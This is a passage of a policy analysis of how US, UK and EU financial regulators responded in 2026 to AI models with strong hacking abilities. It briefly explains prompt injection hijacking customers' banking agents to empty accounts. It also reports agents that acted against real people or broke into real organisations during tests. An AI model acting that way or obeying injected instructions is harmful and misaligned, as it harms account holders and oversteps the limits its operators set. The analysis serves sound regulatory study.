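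That is a reasonable reading of Powell's motives, but it is weaker evidence of the size of the risk, because Powell, like everyone else that day, relied largely on Anthropic's reports about its own model. Bloomberg highlighted one of Anthropic's findings that bears directly on banking. In a test, the model compromised a web browser so that a hostile website could read data from another site the victim had open, such as a bank's. This kind of attack works on the customer's computer, so the bank can't patch the flaw.

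### The legal cost of having no record

The Treasury and the Fed published nothing about the meeting. Ovais Rehman Shah, a master's student at Cornell Law School, criticises this in *A Procedural Framework for Frontier-AI Cyber Risk Convenings*, a post on the Yale Journal on Regulation's blog. He argues that an informal warning still has legal consequences. If one of the five banks later suffers a serious attack, lawyers will ask what its chief executive learned on 7 April and what the bank did about it, and there will be no official account to settle the question.

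Shareholders could sue the directors. Under Delaware law, which governs many large US companies, a board must make a good-faith effort to run a system that brings serious risks to its attention. This duty comes from *Caremark*. In a later case, *Marchand v. Barnhill*, the court added that directors can't ignore a red flag about a risk central to the business. A sustained failure can make them personally liable. No court has decided whether a warning from the Treasury secretary and the Fed chair counts as a red flag, though it very likely would. But a good-faith effort satisfies the duty, so a board that discussed the warning and kept its own notes would probably be safe without an official summary.

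Since 2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US securities markets, has required listed companies to disclose material cyber risks and describe how their boards oversee them. If a bank suffered a breach in 2027, investors might claim that its earlier filings left out something its chief executive had heard at the Treasury. The bank would want to show that it had considered the warning and reasonably judged its filings adequate, which would be difficult if nobody could establish what the warning was.

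Shah's last legal argument is based on consumer protection law. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair business practices, and in *FTC v. Wyndham Worldwide* a court accepted that these include security that is unreasonable given what the company knew. A warning delivered in person adds to what a company knows. The argument is weaker for banks, because the FTC Act exempts them from FTC enforcement and leaves enforcement to bank supervisors. Shah also considers private plaintiffs, who could invoke the same standard.

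Shah predicted that banks' lawyers would fill the gap with their own interpretations, and at least one law firm had already done so in public. Eight days after the meeting, Sullivan & Cromwell's *Treasury Secretary and Federal Reserve Chair Warn Bank CEOs About Cybersecurity Risks* (2026) described it from news reports and advised companies to patch faster, check their software suppliers, limit who can reach which systems and get better at detecting intruders. The firm conceded that none of this was new. Its memo supports Shah's point about private guesswork, but it also suggests that the banks didn't need minutes of the meeting to know how to defend themselves. The missing record matters more for later lawsuits than for the banks' security.

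### Would a written procedure have helped?

Shah wants the Treasury, the Fed and two other federal bank supervisors to agree with CISA on a minimum procedure for meetings of this kind. The other two are the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits. The procedure has four parts:

1. The agencies say in advance what would justify a meeting: a credible assessment that a model goes well beyond earlier tools, evidence that it works against software supervised firms use, and a finding that ordinary supervisory channels won't do.
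2. They specify who must come. Shah suggests the chief executives of systemically important banks and other financial firms, together with major organisations in energy and health care.
3. They send the attendees a written summary, which stays confidential under the legal privilege that covers bank examinations.
4. Each attendee passes the summary to its board's risk committee, documents its response and takes the findings into account in its regular risk assessments.

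He thinks agencies eventually write such things down anyway, and do it badly if they wait for an emergency. After criminals shut down the Colonial Pipeline in 2021, the Transportation Security Administration issued emergency cyber rules for pipelines and then spent two years revising them.

Speed is one reason for officials to prefer an unrecorded conversation, but they could provide a summary a week after the meeting without delaying anything. Shah's conditions wouldn't have caused much delay either, since he would also let the agencies call a meeting in other circumstances.

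Secrecy is a better reason, because on 7 April almost none of the flaws that Mythos Preview had found had a patch, and government networks aren't a safe place for secrets. Bloomberg's *Trio of Hacks at Treasury Exposes Pattern That Has Banks Nervous* (2025) counted three major hacks at the Treasury in five years. The examination privilege can keep a document from plaintiffs but not from hackers. Still, a useful summary could say that officials find the claims about the model credible and explain what they expect banks to do, without describing any flaws.

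A written warning could also have set a precedent too early, by committing the country's two most senior financial officials to a view of evidence that no independent tester had yet reported on. Shah answers that they had already committed themselves by calling the meeting, because the executives left knowing they had received an important message. He is mostly right, but he underrates how much vagueness helps the banks. A written summary records when a bank knew of the danger, and a plaintiff can use that date as easily as the bank can.

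Shah's proposal is also inconsistent. He writes that it would not change any institution's obligations, yet its fourth part would require banks to brief a committee, document their analysis and update their assessments. He would put these requirements in a joint statement or supervisory letter, neither of which can create a legal duty. The agencies could only encourage banks to take these steps unless they wrote a rule.

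The confidential summary is the best option. It would need to be only a few pages long, and it would give every party the same starting point. Officials could also have sent it to the many smaller banks that were not represented at the meeting.

### New York's two letters

On 21 May the New York Department of Financial Services published two letters to the firms it regulates, which include banks, insurers, credit unions and the New York branches of foreign banks. Cybersecurity Dive puts the number of regulated firms at more than 3,000.

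The department had more evidence to go on than Bessent and Powell had in April. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NYDFS Issues Guidance on Frontier AI Cyber Risks, Heightened Cyber Threat Environments* says that earlier in May, Google's threat researchers had reported the first case they knew of in which attackers exploited an unpublished vulnerability with a technique that AI had developed. The law firm's account does not link the attack to Mythos Preview or to a bank.

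One letter is an advisory to heads of information security about frontier models. The other gives guidance for any "heightened cybersecurity threat environment". The department defines this as a period when cyber risks are "significantly elevated" and so have "a high likelihood of impacting" a firm's systems, non-public information or operations, as quoted by the law firm Alston & Bird. A war or a change in technology could cause one. The department gave the release of frontier AI models as an example.

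The guidance groups its suggestions under three aims.

| Aim | Main measures |
|---|---|
| Give attackers fewer ways in | Fix flaws that attackers are already using, especially in systems exposed to the internet; close network ports nobody needs; use login checks that resist phishing; divide the network so that an intruder can't move around freely |
| Notice attacks sooner | Keep detection tools up to date; record unusual activity and follow it up promptly; check code from suppliers; train staff to recognise deception |
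| Recover faster | Test backups and how long it takes to restore from them; rehearse plans for responding to an attack; prepare for long outages |

In the advisory, the department asked firms to reconsider how quickly they fix flaws and whether to replace systems that have reached the end of their life. It also said that people should check AI-written code before it goes into use, and that firms should map their dependence on critical suppliers and on those suppliers' own suppliers. The last suggestion addresses the hidden shared dependencies that worried the ESRB.

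Hardly any of the measures are specific to AI. That counts in the letters' favour, because testing backups is a sensible use of a bank's money even if Anthropic exaggerated. The measures also strengthen the kind of weak defences that the models beat in AISI's spring tests.

#### How advice becomes an expectation

The department stated that neither letter creates a new requirement. Whether a firm should adopt a measure depends on its circumstances. But the letters can change what counts as reasonable security, because New York's cybersecurity regulation, Part 500, already requires firms to assess their risks.

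Suppose an insurer gives itself 45 days to fix serious flaws, and its risk assessment justifies this by how long attackers usually take to build an exploit. After 21 May the insurer has a letter from its regulator warning that AI may shorten that time considerably. It may keep the 45-day limit if it records a good reason. If it never reconsiders the limit, an examiner can find that its risk assessment is out of date. That would breach Part 500 itself, so the examiner wouldn't need to treat the letter as law.

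Davis Wright Tremaine expects examiners to ask whether firms have tightened their repair deadlines and put them in writing. Greenberg Traurig's *NYDFS Issues Dual Guidance on Heightened Cybersecurity Threats, Frontier AI Risks* likewise concludes that the letters "preview examination expectations". The letters may also affect suppliers if banks write the measures into their contracts. In a lawsuit over a breach, the letters would be evidence of what the firm knew. Shah feared the April meeting would be used the same way, but unlike that private meeting, the letters are available for everyone to read.

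Law firms earn money from worried clients, so their tone calls for some caution. *NYDFS Issues Two Industry Letters Addressing Heightened Cybersecurity Risks* (Alvarez, Gaul and colleagues, 2026) advises regulated firms to treat the letters as "an urgent call to action". But that article and Davis Wright Tremaine both point to the department's record of taking enforcement action against firms that fall behind its expectations, which makes the prediction more believable.

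Data Protection Report's *NYDFS issues guidance in a heightened cybersecurity environment* (2026) raises the more serious difficulty that each new model will push the threat level up again, so the "heightened" environment will become normal. The department's definition has no test for when such a period ends. If it never ends, measures meant for unusual times become a permanent standard without the public consultation that a binding rule would need.

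The department was right, though, to warn that these capabilities "may become more available soon". Anthropic made Fable 5 generally available 19 days later.

New York is also unusual in giving a financial regulator power over AI developers. A state law signed in December 2025 requires developers to publish information about their safety protocols and to report security incidents within 72 hours. Amendments to that law let the Department of Financial Services, which tells banks to patch faster because of frontier models, write and enforce rules on how the large developers of those models manage risk.

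### The federal supervisors' summer documents

The OCC supervises 961 banks, which together hold about two-thirds of all US bank assets. Its required annual report to Congress, the *Cybersecurity and Financial System Resilience Report* (2026), published in June, lists AI last among eight current and emerging threats, after others such as ransomware, quantum computing and cryptocurrency. The OCC wrote that AI lowers the barrier for attackers and makes "rapid vulnerability discovery and exploitation" possible. It had used much the same words in its spring report on risks to banks. The June report does not name Mythos Preview.

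The more useful part of the report describes weaknesses that OCC examiners had already found in how banks install patches and handle systems near the end of their life. Some banks struggle to keep up with new technology while they maintain old systems. The OCC gives no numbers, but it inspects these banks, so its findings are better evidence of slow patching inside banks than a general survey of companies.

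Federal rules already require a bank to notify its regulator within 36 hours of determining that it has had a serious computer-security incident. They also require a supplier to alert its bank customers as soon as possible when an incident has disrupted, or is likely to disrupt, a service for four hours or more. The OCC, the Fed and the FDIC can jointly examine important technology suppliers, which gives them some view of the shared systems that worry macroprudential authorities.

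The OCC fully examines each bank, including its cyber defences, every 12 to 18 months. That is slow compared with the pace at which AI models are improving, since their abilities double every few months by AISI's measure. The OCC can examine a bank more often when it sees a need, and it monitors banks between examinations.

On 16 July the same three agencies addressed a weakness in how they protect the sensitive material examiners collect from banks. A list of a bank's unrepaired flaws, for example, would be very valuable to an attacker. The Federal Reserve's *Agencies issue joint statement on handling of highly sensitive information* (2026) describes new procedures, such as reading the most sensitive documents at the bank instead of copying them to agency systems. The agencies also promised to tell a bank within 72 hours of discovering any material breach involving its confidential supervisory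 information, unless the law prevents it. They did not mention AI, and banks already had other reasons for concern. In June 2025 Bloomberg reported that hacks at the Treasury had caused a growing rift between the department and banks, and that the department had lost many of its cybersecurity leaders that year.

The statement is a sensible, low-effort response because it removes a target for attackers, whatever the newest models can do. However, the agencies have given themselves twice as long to report a breach as they give banks.

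Two days earlier the administration had launched a larger project, a clearinghouse for vulnerabilities called Gold Eagle. Charfoos, Reed and colleagues (2026), in *White House Launches ‘Gold Eagle’ AI-Driven Cybersecurity Vulnerability Clearinghouse*, trace it to an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June, after postponing the signing in May because he worried about hindering AI development. Gold Eagle is based in the Treasury and supported by the Pentagon, CISA and others. According to Steptoe's *Gold Eagle AI-Powered Vulnerability Coordination and Remediation Platform Takes Flight*, its tasks under the order are to coordinate the search for flaws to avoid duplicate work, confirm that the flaws are real, and decide which patches should go out first.

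In principle, the project fits the evidence well, because someone has to decide which of the thousands of reported flaws matter most. The White House (2026) promised patching "at a speed and scale never seen before", but said the project would use existing authorities and resources. Volunteer maintainers who already have too many reports will need more help than better sorting.

Banks take part in Gold Eagle voluntarily. *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub* (Pape, 2026) reports a cybersecurity lawyer's warning that a bank could expose itself to regulators or lawsuits by submitting vulnerabilities. The risk comes from creating a record, whereas the April meeting may hurt banks because no record of it exists. If the warning is right, the banks with the most vulnerabilities to report will have the strongest reason to withhold them.

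### Since September 2026

AI dominated Bessent's testimony to the House Financial Services Committee on 15 September, and members of both parties were anxious about it (Williams, 2026, *Amid protesters and a midterm, AI dominates Bessent hearing*). Bessent opposed any exemption from liability for AI laboratories, telling the committee that the "best way to guarantee safety" was to hold developers "liable for what they build and generate". A bank that had been attacked might welcome this position, but no new law came with it.

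#### Narrower grounds for action against banks

New limits on when bank examiners can act may be the most consequential change of the autumn, though they have little to do with AI. FedScoop's *Financial agency rule changes leave banks open to cyber threats* describes them. Under principles that the Fed published in September, its staff can base an enforcement action on an "unsafe or unsound" practice only if they believe it creates "an abnormal probability of abnormal harm" to the bank's financial condition. The OCC and the FDIC adopted a rule with a similar purpose. In October, Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, asked all three agencies to reverse course. On her reading, the OCC and FDIC rule requires examiners to show that material harm is likely, and showing that it is possible or plausible is no longer enough.

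One argument for the change is that examiners who chase minor faults take up the time of engineers who should be fixing major ones. But the test is poorly suited to severe cyber attacks. Nobody has a good estimate of how likely an AI-enabled attack on a bank is, so an examiner will find it hard to prove that the probability is abnormal. The test is also based on harm to the individual bank, so examiners can miss the danger of a flaw that many banks share.

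The OCC's June report notes that examiners can still cite a bank for breaking existing rules, which require banks to protect customer information against anticipated threats. How far this power makes up for the narrower test will depend on how examiners use it. The easing began before Mythos Preview. In December 2025 the OCC proposed to apply its stricter risk governance standards only to banks with at least $700 billion in assets, up from $50 billion.

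#### Smaller banks

On 29 September Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, urged boards and managers to take an active part in preventing cyber incidents. Campbell's *Bowman* (2026), an American Banker report, adds that she wanted supervisors to fit their oversight to a bank's size and complexity. Most US banks are small. Of the 961 the OCC supervises, 695 have less than $1 billion in assets.

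Small banks' main help so far has come from a private company. In October the Independent Community Bankers of America, a trade association, announced an agreement with OpenAI. It offers eligible member banks training and subsidised access to OpenAI's defensive tools, according to the press release reproduced in Business News This Week's *ICBA, OpenAI Announce Strategic Alliance to Bring Frontier AI Cybersecurity Capabilities*. The arrangement could reduce the gap between small banks and the large ones that Bessent and Powell called in, but OpenAI's programme requirements determine which small banks qualify.

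#### AI inside the banks

In April, federal agencies revised their guidance on how banks should manage the risks of the models they use, but left out generative AI and agents. Pape (2026), in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*, reported on 24 September that state attorneys general wanted Congress to take the opposite approach.

The OCC partly filled the gap on 4 November with a framework for its examiners. National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* explains that examiners will consider factors including what an AI system is allowed to do, which data it can access, whether a person approves important decisions, and whether the bank can stop the system and reverse harmful actions. The OCC, like New York's regulator, said it was adding no requirements.

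The risk from customers' own AI agents is different from that of an outsider with a powerful model, but the two overlap. An attacker can take control of an agent by hiding instructions in a web page or message that it reads, which is called prompt injection. If the agent has access to a bank account, the attacker may be able to empty the account. The Bank Policy Institute, which represents banks, argued in November that customers' agents should not yet have such access, according to FedScoop's *Treasury nominee noncommittal on responsibility for rogue AI agents in accounts*. At a Senate hearing, Rebekah Jurata, the nominee for a senior Treasury post, declined to take a position on who should pay when an agent makes an unauthorised transfer.

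Fed board member Michael Barr described a more systemic danger on 16 November. AI agents that watch for better interest rates or signs of trouble could move many customers' money at once, causing a bank run within minutes and leaving supervisors little time to step in. A cyber attack could set off such a run, but a run could also happen without one.

#### The November outages

In November, customers of Wells Fargo, Bank of America, U.S. Bank, Chase and other large banks reported disruptions. Bessent told CBS on 22 November that people shouldn't worry (Phillips, 2026, *Bessent Downplays Bank Outage Fears*). He said banks were patching their systems because of advances in AI, and that this could cause "a glitch". He compared the process to a vaccine that leaves a sore arm but brings lasting protection. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, gave a similar warning about "bumps in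 the road" the same day.

Bessent's explanation implies that hurried patching caused the outages, but Phillips reports no finding that ties a particular bank's outage to a particular patch. JPMorganChase disclosed a cyber attack on some of its suppliers but said it was unrelated to the disruption. Microsoft also had a long outage that month, which it blamed on a months-old glitch combined with other factors. Until the banks publish the causes of their outages, the vaccine comparison is a plausible and reassuring guess.

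Days later the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, which collects banks' reports of suspicious transactions, took some systems offline after an intruder got into them. On 1 December the heads of the OCC, the FDIC and the credit union regulator appeared with Bowman before the House Financial Services Committee. According to FedScoop's *Financial regulators defend cyber practices as AI attacks escalate*, Jonathan Gould of the OCC said that his agency was looking critically at its public websites, and Bowman said that the Fed worked closely with banks to understand how they use AI to find and patch flaws. Maxine Waters, the committee's senior Democrat, cited the Treasury intrusion and doubted that the regulators took the threat seriously enough. The article mentions no new requirement for banks.

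## The United Kingdom: state testing of models and a joint statement

When the British financial authorities set out their position on frontier models in writing on 15 May, a government laboratory had already tested Mythos Preview and published results. When Bessent and Powell spoke to the American bankers five weeks earlier, they had little evidence beyond Anthropic's own claims.

### Who does what

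AISI is a laboratory within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It measures what models can do and has no authority over banks. The NCSC, the country's technical authority on cyber security, advises defenders, gives them threat intelligence and coordinates nationally.

The Bank of England supervises banks and insurers through its Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), and also oversees payment and clearing systems. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) regulates how firms treat customers and behave in markets. The Bank's Financial Policy Committee (FPC) is responsible for macroprudential oversight, which covers the financial system as a whole. The Treasury sets policy. All of them meet the industry in the Cross Market Operational Resilience Group (CMORG), which the Bank co-chairs with UK Finance, the banks' trade association.

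In June Meg Hillier, the Labour MP who chairs the House of Commons Treasury Committee, asked which of these bodies was in the lead. Andrew Bailey, the Bank's governor, replied in a public letter on 9 July that cyber resilience is "inherently a shared responsibility", and mentioned only in a footnote that the Treasury is the lead department for the financial sector (Bailey, 2026). That arrangement may work well enough for writing guidance, but it would work less well if several banks went down at once.

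### The joint statement of 15 May

The Bank, the FCA and the Treasury addressed their statement to all regulated firms and to operators of market infrastructure, such as clearing houses. The statement, which the FCA published on its website, covers five areas.

| Area | What the authorities want from firms |
|---|---|
| Governance and strategy | Boards that understand the risk well enough to direct spending, including on old systems that suppliers no longer support; a decision on whether insurance is adequate |
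| Vulnerabilities | Sort and fix flaws faster, more often and in greater numbers, with automation where appropriate, while controlling the risk of outages |
| Third parties | Know which outside software and services run inside the firm, including open-source code, and be ready to fix flaws that others report in bulk |
| Protection | Limit what an attacker could reach; consider AI-enabled defences that work as fast as AI-driven attacks |
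| Response and recovery | Restore services quickly; consider the effective practices that the regulators published in October 2025 |

New York's letters followed six days later and contain much the same advice. The British authorities attached a similar disclaimer. They wrote in the main text that firms "need to take action", but said in a footnote that they did not intend to introduce new expectations and were only reinforcing existing messages.

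Baker McKenzie, a law firm, still reads the statement as "a clear supervisory signal" about how the FCA will apply its existing rules. Those rules require a British bank to decide how much disruption each of its important services can tolerate and to show that it could stay within that limit in a "severe but plausible" scenario. Bailey told the committee that frontier AI raises the bar for what counts as severe but plausible. So even without a rule change, a bank that used to plan for the failure of one supplier may have to plan for an attack on several at once.

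Baker McKenzie found it unclear whether every firm should consider AI-enabled defences or only firms that use frontier AI themselves. The first reading makes more sense, since attackers don't care whether a target uses AI. Baker McKenzie advises firms to write down their reasons for either choice.

### Do the models exceed a skilled practitioner?

The authorities' boldest claim in the statement is that the models' cyber capabilities are "already exceeding what a skilled practitioner could achieve", at higher speed, greater scale and lower cost.

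AISI's tests support the part about cost. It later estimated that a full attempt on a simulated network costs far less than an expert would charge for the same work. The rest is harder to support. AISI rates the difficulty of its tasks by how long an expert would need, so it believes that an expert could finish all of them. Such tests can show that a model matches a skilled person for less money, but not that it can do something the person could not. Mythos Preview also failed in many of its attempts, even though nobody was defending the networks. AISI disclosed that the networks were undefended, but the authorities left this out.

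Their wording is closer to Anthropic's launch claim that models could surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting flaws. Anthropic's claim is narrower, because "cyber capabilities" also includes getting into a network unnoticed and staying there. In May, the officials' sentence went further than AISI's published tests, though they may have had evidence they couldn't publish. It became easier to defend in December, when two OpenAI models took over AISI's hardened network.

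Bailey was more cautious in July, writing that success in a simulation does not by itself show that a model could reliably attack a well-defended real target. He wrote that other evidence suggested the best models still struggled to work reliably and covertly in harder conditions. He added that they could be expensive to use at scale, which might hold back attackers with less money. This doesn't quite contradict the joint statement's reference to "lower cost", since a model can be cheaper than an expert and still too expensive for a small-time criminal to run for weeks.

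His own language had also become milder. In April, he suggested that Anthropic might have found a way to "crack the whole cyber risk world open", according to CNA's *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system*.

The overstatement probably did little harm, because the measures in the table would be sensible even if the models were no more capable than AISI found. AISI's results are also good evidence for the statement's warning that firms which have underinvested in basic security will become increasingly exposed.

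### What a public tester adds, and its limits

Bailey's letter shows how officials benefit from having their own tester. He cited AISI's evaluation when he stated as fact that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was a step change in cyber capability. But he wrote only that Anthropic "claimed" to have found thousands of possible flaws in open-source software with Mythos Preview. AISI's evaluation also let him tell Parliament that Mythos Preview was no longer the only model of its kind, without relying on OpenAI's publicity.

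A public tester can also reassure people. AISI found in April that Mythos Preview could take over small and weakly defended networks, which is serious but much narrower than being able to break into anything.

The main limit on AISI's testing is access to the models. Anthropic decided who could use Mythos Preview, so AISI could test it only with Anthropic's agreement. A developer that controls access can influence which version the testers see, how early they see it and how long they have. AISI's hardest test also required OpenAI's models to have their public safeguards switched off, which presumably needed OpenAI's help. AISI therefore has a reason to stay on good terms with the companies it checks. It doesn't have this problem with open-weight models, which anyone can download.

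AISI also cannot check everything a developer claims. Its ranges measure how well a model attacks a network and cannot be used to verify a count of thousands of flaws in other people's software. The ranges imitate ordinary companies and an industrial site, so a bank's payment systems might be easier or harder to attack. Testing can stop too, as it did this year when AISI paused its riskiest work because its own agents had acted against real people.

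The largest gap in the public evidence concerns banks' defences. The risk to a bank depends on its defences as well as on the attacker's model. The public can look up how well GPT-6 Astra attacks a network, but the evidence about defences is confidential. Bailey explained that information on individual firms' preparedness was supervisory and that he could give only an aggregate picture. That picture describes what the Bank was assessing but includes no finding on how ready the banks were, so the public has to trust the Bank on how well British banks would withstand an attack.

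### The June guidance and the July report

CMORG published guidance for firms at the start of June, with active help from the NCSC. Financial Institutions News' *Operational resilience group publishes frontier AI guidance* (2026) says it consolidates what industry and public authorities had already said about frontier models. A&O Shearman's *CMORG guidance on frontier AI and cyber resilience* (2026) reports that firms may have to cut the time they take to fix flaws from weeks to days. Verizon's figures suggest that organisations typically take more than a month. To fix flaws within days, many firms would have to reorganise how they test and install software.

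On 7 July the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) gave the FPC's view that progress in frontier AI since December had brought "a significant increase" in the risks to financial stability from cyber and operational weaknesses. Serious cyber incidents were already increasing before the newest models. Oakes, an FPC member, said in a May speech that the NCSC had counted over 200 nationally significant incidents in 2025, up from 89 in 2024.

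The FPC was worried about patching as well as attacks. Bailey wrote in his letter that a large number of newly found flaws could become a systemic risk even if nobody exploited them. Firms and their suppliers would have to change their software so often, and test the changes so quickly, that mistakes and outages could spread through connected systems. If Bessent was right about the American bank outages in November, they were a mild example of this.

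Cyprus Mail's *BoE warns of financial risks from AI-related tech bets* (2026) reports that the Bank found it unclear whether better AI would help attackers or defenders more. Bailey wrote that the answer depended on how quickly firms improved at finding and fixing flaws, whether the next advances suited attack or defence, and how soon criminals got hold of frontier models. The FPC considered three scenarios in which these factors develop differently. Like the ESRB's, they are illustrations, not forecasts. Firms may face many more flaws in all three, so the case for faster and safer patching is stronger than the case for any particular prediction about attacks.

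UK Finance (2026) summarised the report in almost the same words as Bailey, writing that cyber risk was not new but frontier AI could change its "speed, scale and economics". As a trade association, UK Finance might have been expected to complain about the cost of faster patching, but it also helps to run CMORG.

#### Recovering after the defences fail

The more expensive ideas concern recovery. Bailey wrote that the Bank was considering whether to expect more of the systems behind the most critical services. One option is a "bare metal rebuild", in which a bank reconstructs a system from scratch in an isolated environment so that no trace of the intruder remains. Another is a stand-in facility that would provide a minimum level of service while the main system was down.

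By October the Bank was working with banks on such options. The Straits Times' *G-7 to launch exercises to guard against AI cyberattacks* reports that a deputy governor said banks could no longer assume their defences were immune to AI-enabled attacks. Bailey's letter does not estimate the cost of any of this. Unlike faster patching, a stand-in facility would be a large investment against an event that has not yet happened, but it would also help after an ordinary ransomware attack or another faulty update like CrowdStrike's.

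#### A forum for the largest firms

In July the Bank also started a forum where firms share what they have learned from using frontier AI for defence. The Bank of England's *Frontier AI Information Sharing Forum (FAISF)* lists the members as systemically important banks and market infrastructures in groups with UK headquarters, together with the FCA, the Treasury and the NCSC. The Bank publishes some of the lessons. One article, the Bank's *Frontier AI*, is about designing a harness, the software around a model that connects it to other systems and keeps it under control. Smaller banks can read the articles but do not take part in the forum's discussions. Bailey told the committee that the Bank had also contacted non-systemic firms about the risks.

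### Criticism that the response was too slow

The Treasury Committee accused the Bank of taking a "wait-and-see" approach to AI. The Bank rejected this in a letter that lawmakers published on 16 April, and pointed to its scenario analysis and simulations. It had written the letter on 1 April, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, although press reports connected the exchange with the model. The committee was concerned about AI in finance generally, including how trading agents might behave in a falling market.

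Hillier criticised the Treasury over the Critical Third Parties regime, which lets it designate suppliers that the financial system depends on so that financial regulators can oversee them directly. CNA reports that the Treasury would not commit to bringing major AI and cloud companies into the regime before the end of 2026. Hillier spoke of "apparent inertia" and said the powers were "sitting unused while we remain vulnerable". Lucy Rigby, a Treasury minister, expected the first decisions during the year but would not name the firms under consideration.

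Hillier had a good point. The joint statement tells each bank to manage its own suppliers, but hundreds of banks each sending a questionnaire to the same cloud company have much less influence over it than one regulator with legal powers. On 9 July Bailey said he expected the first designations within days. He also warned that some important suppliers might not meet the threshold. Like the European Banking Authority's power over suppliers, the regime can't cover a developer that no bank depends on.

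Connor Axiotes, writing in the Daily Mail, called the Bank's cyber defences unsophisticated. Bailey (2026), in *Letter from the Governor to the Daily Mail*, replied on 23 July that this was "totally wrong, unfounded and dangerous", but said he couldn't discuss the defences in detail for security reasons, so readers had no way to judge which of them was right. Bailey also repeated the Bank's call for more international coordination on testing models before developers release them widely.

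None of these critics thought that the authorities had asked too much of the banks.

### Agents, exercises and firmer guidance

During the year the FPC widened its attention from software flaws to include AI agents. On 1 April it said firms had not yet deployed agents in ways that posed a systemic risk. At the end of June Sarah Breeden, the deputy governor for financial stability, signalled for the first time that agents might need rules of their own, because existing frameworks "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents". It was later disclosed that agents had broken into real organisations during tests. LBC's *AI hacking incidents heighten risks to financial security, Bank of England warns* reports that the FPC thought these incidents reinforced its call for firms to prepare, and that Bailey said work to test and understand the technology "must accelerate".

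In the November edition of the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), the FPC pointed to more sophisticated agents and more capable open-weight models. It concluded that cyber and operational risks were becoming "a more prominent threat to financial stability". Both this judgement and the evidence for it were stronger than in July. The growth of open-weight models bears most directly on Bailey's July list of reassuring factors, which included developers' restrictions on access to their most powerful models.

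The Bank and the FCA also surveyed firms. Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026) reports that 88% of respondents expected the cyber capabilities of frontier AI to have a moderate or high effect on their risk profile within two years. The figure reflects firms' opinions and combines those that expected a moderate effect with those that expected a high one.

#### Rehearsing an attack

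The exercises are more likely to show how well the system would cope. In October CMORG simulated the disruption of a global cloud provider. Shared dependence on such providers is behind much of the concern, and the exercise tests it regardless of what causes the failure. The authorities scheduled a second exercise for December on how they would coordinate during simultaneous incidents involving frontier AI, which should test the "shared responsibility" in Bailey's letter in practice.

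The Bank will then include a frontier AI scenario in its 2027 Cyber and Operational Resilience Stress Test. Such tests examine how firms would respond to an attack that had already succeeded, how quickly they would restore services and how the wider system would be affected in the meantime. They don't measure how likely the attack is. The Bank is also updating CBEST, in which specialists use intelligence about real attackers to try to break into a firm's systems. CBEST may produce the most useful evidence, because real banks have security teams, which AISI's ranges lack. However, firms and supervisors normally keep the results confidential.

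#### The November consultation

On 23 November the Bank, the PRA and the FCA proposed joint guidance on cyber risk, open for comment until 26 February 2027. They again said they were adding no rules. But A&O Shearman's *Proposed Financial Services Cyber And AI Guidance* (2026) notes that the regulators intend to use the guidance in supervision and enforcement, with the NCSC's Cyber Assessment Framework as a key benchmark. Boards would receive figures on their firm's backlog of unpatched flaws, among other things, which would make it difficult for directors to claim later that they hadn't known about the problems.

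British regulators can also hold named senior managers personally responsible for failing to take reasonable steps. In one case, the PRA found that a manager had not taken reasonable steps because they relied on a supplier's confirmations, some of which were only statements of intent. The regulators say they judge such decisions by the circumstances at the time. That may do little to reassure a manager with minutes to choose between leaving an intruder in the system and shutting down a payment service, when the shutdown itself could exceed the bank's limit for disruption.

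A&O Shearman says it has seen attacks by AI agents in recent live incidents, which would be important evidence if the firm had given any details. It also advises companies on this kind of problem, so it stands to gain if they are worried about it.

The draft guidance would not apply to UK branches of overseas firms, whereas New York's letters cover foreign banks' branches in New York. It would carry more weight than anything in the May statement for the firms it covers. British supervisors were increasing their demands in the same autumn that American supervisors narrowed the grounds on which examiners can act.

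## The European Union: a systemic risk warning and action plans from large banks

On 7 July 2026, the day the Bank of England published its summer financial stability report, two European institutions took more formal steps than British or American authorities had. The ESRB published a warning that frontier models endanger the financial system as a whole. The European Central Bank (ECB), which directly supervises the largest banks in the euro area, told those banks to submit plans for dealing with the threat by 31 October.

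The ESRB had adopted its warning on 25 June. The published text already mentions the ECB's letter and its deadline, so officials evidently planned the two together. Christine Lagarde, the ECB's president, also chairs the ESRB.

### What a warning can compel

An ESRB warning isn't binding. The ESRB brings together senior officials from the EU's central banks and financial supervisors, but it can't itself inspect a bank, fine it or take away its licence.

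The EU regulation that created the ESRB in 2010 gives it two formal tools, recommendations and warnings. In a recommendation, the ESRB can ask governments or authorities to take particular steps, and they must then report what they have done or justify doing nothing. A warning identifies a serious risk and requires no reply. The ESRB can keep a warning confidential and needs two-thirds of the votes cast to publish one, so publication at least shows broad agreement among its voting members.

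ESRB recommendations can lead to action. In December 2021 the ESRB recommended that European authorities develop a way to coordinate during a major cross-border cyber incident, and they have since set one up. For frontier AI, the ESRB instead issued a warning, which is a weaker tool than a recommendation. The warning, *Systemic cyber risks stemming from frontier artificial intelligence models* (2026), asked the ESRB's own members to "consider the implications" of the models when they make policy, and set them no deadline.

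The ESRB was therefore largely addressing the organisations that sit on its own board, but its warning gave them something to cite. The ECB referred to it when it told banks to act immediately. Within two days the Central Bank of Cyprus had also cited it and said it expected the firms it supervises to take all necessary measures, according to Cyprus Mail's *CBC urges stronger cyber resilience amid AI risks* (2026). A supervisor that did nothing after the warning would find its inaction hard to explain if a serious attack followed.

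In late June, the ESRB had less than three months of evidence about the new models, and a recommendation would have needed specific measures. A warning was a reasonable choice at that stage, given that the ESRB also promised to reassess the risk every quarter and consider further action.

### From more flaws to simultaneous failures

The ESRB argues that serious flaws in widely used software used to be found fairly rarely, so a bank could assess each one individually. It would consider the flaw's severity, how likely attackers were to use it and what it could do to the bank's own systems, then fix the worst flaws first. The ESRB expects frontier models to find too many serious flaws for banks to keep up with these assessments.

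Banks also have less time to patch their software. Building a working exploit used to take experts days or weeks, and the ESRB writes that models can now do it in "minutes or hours". Attackers can study a patch to find the flaw it fixes, so the ESRB foresees periods in which a bank can't test and install a patch before an attack is ready.

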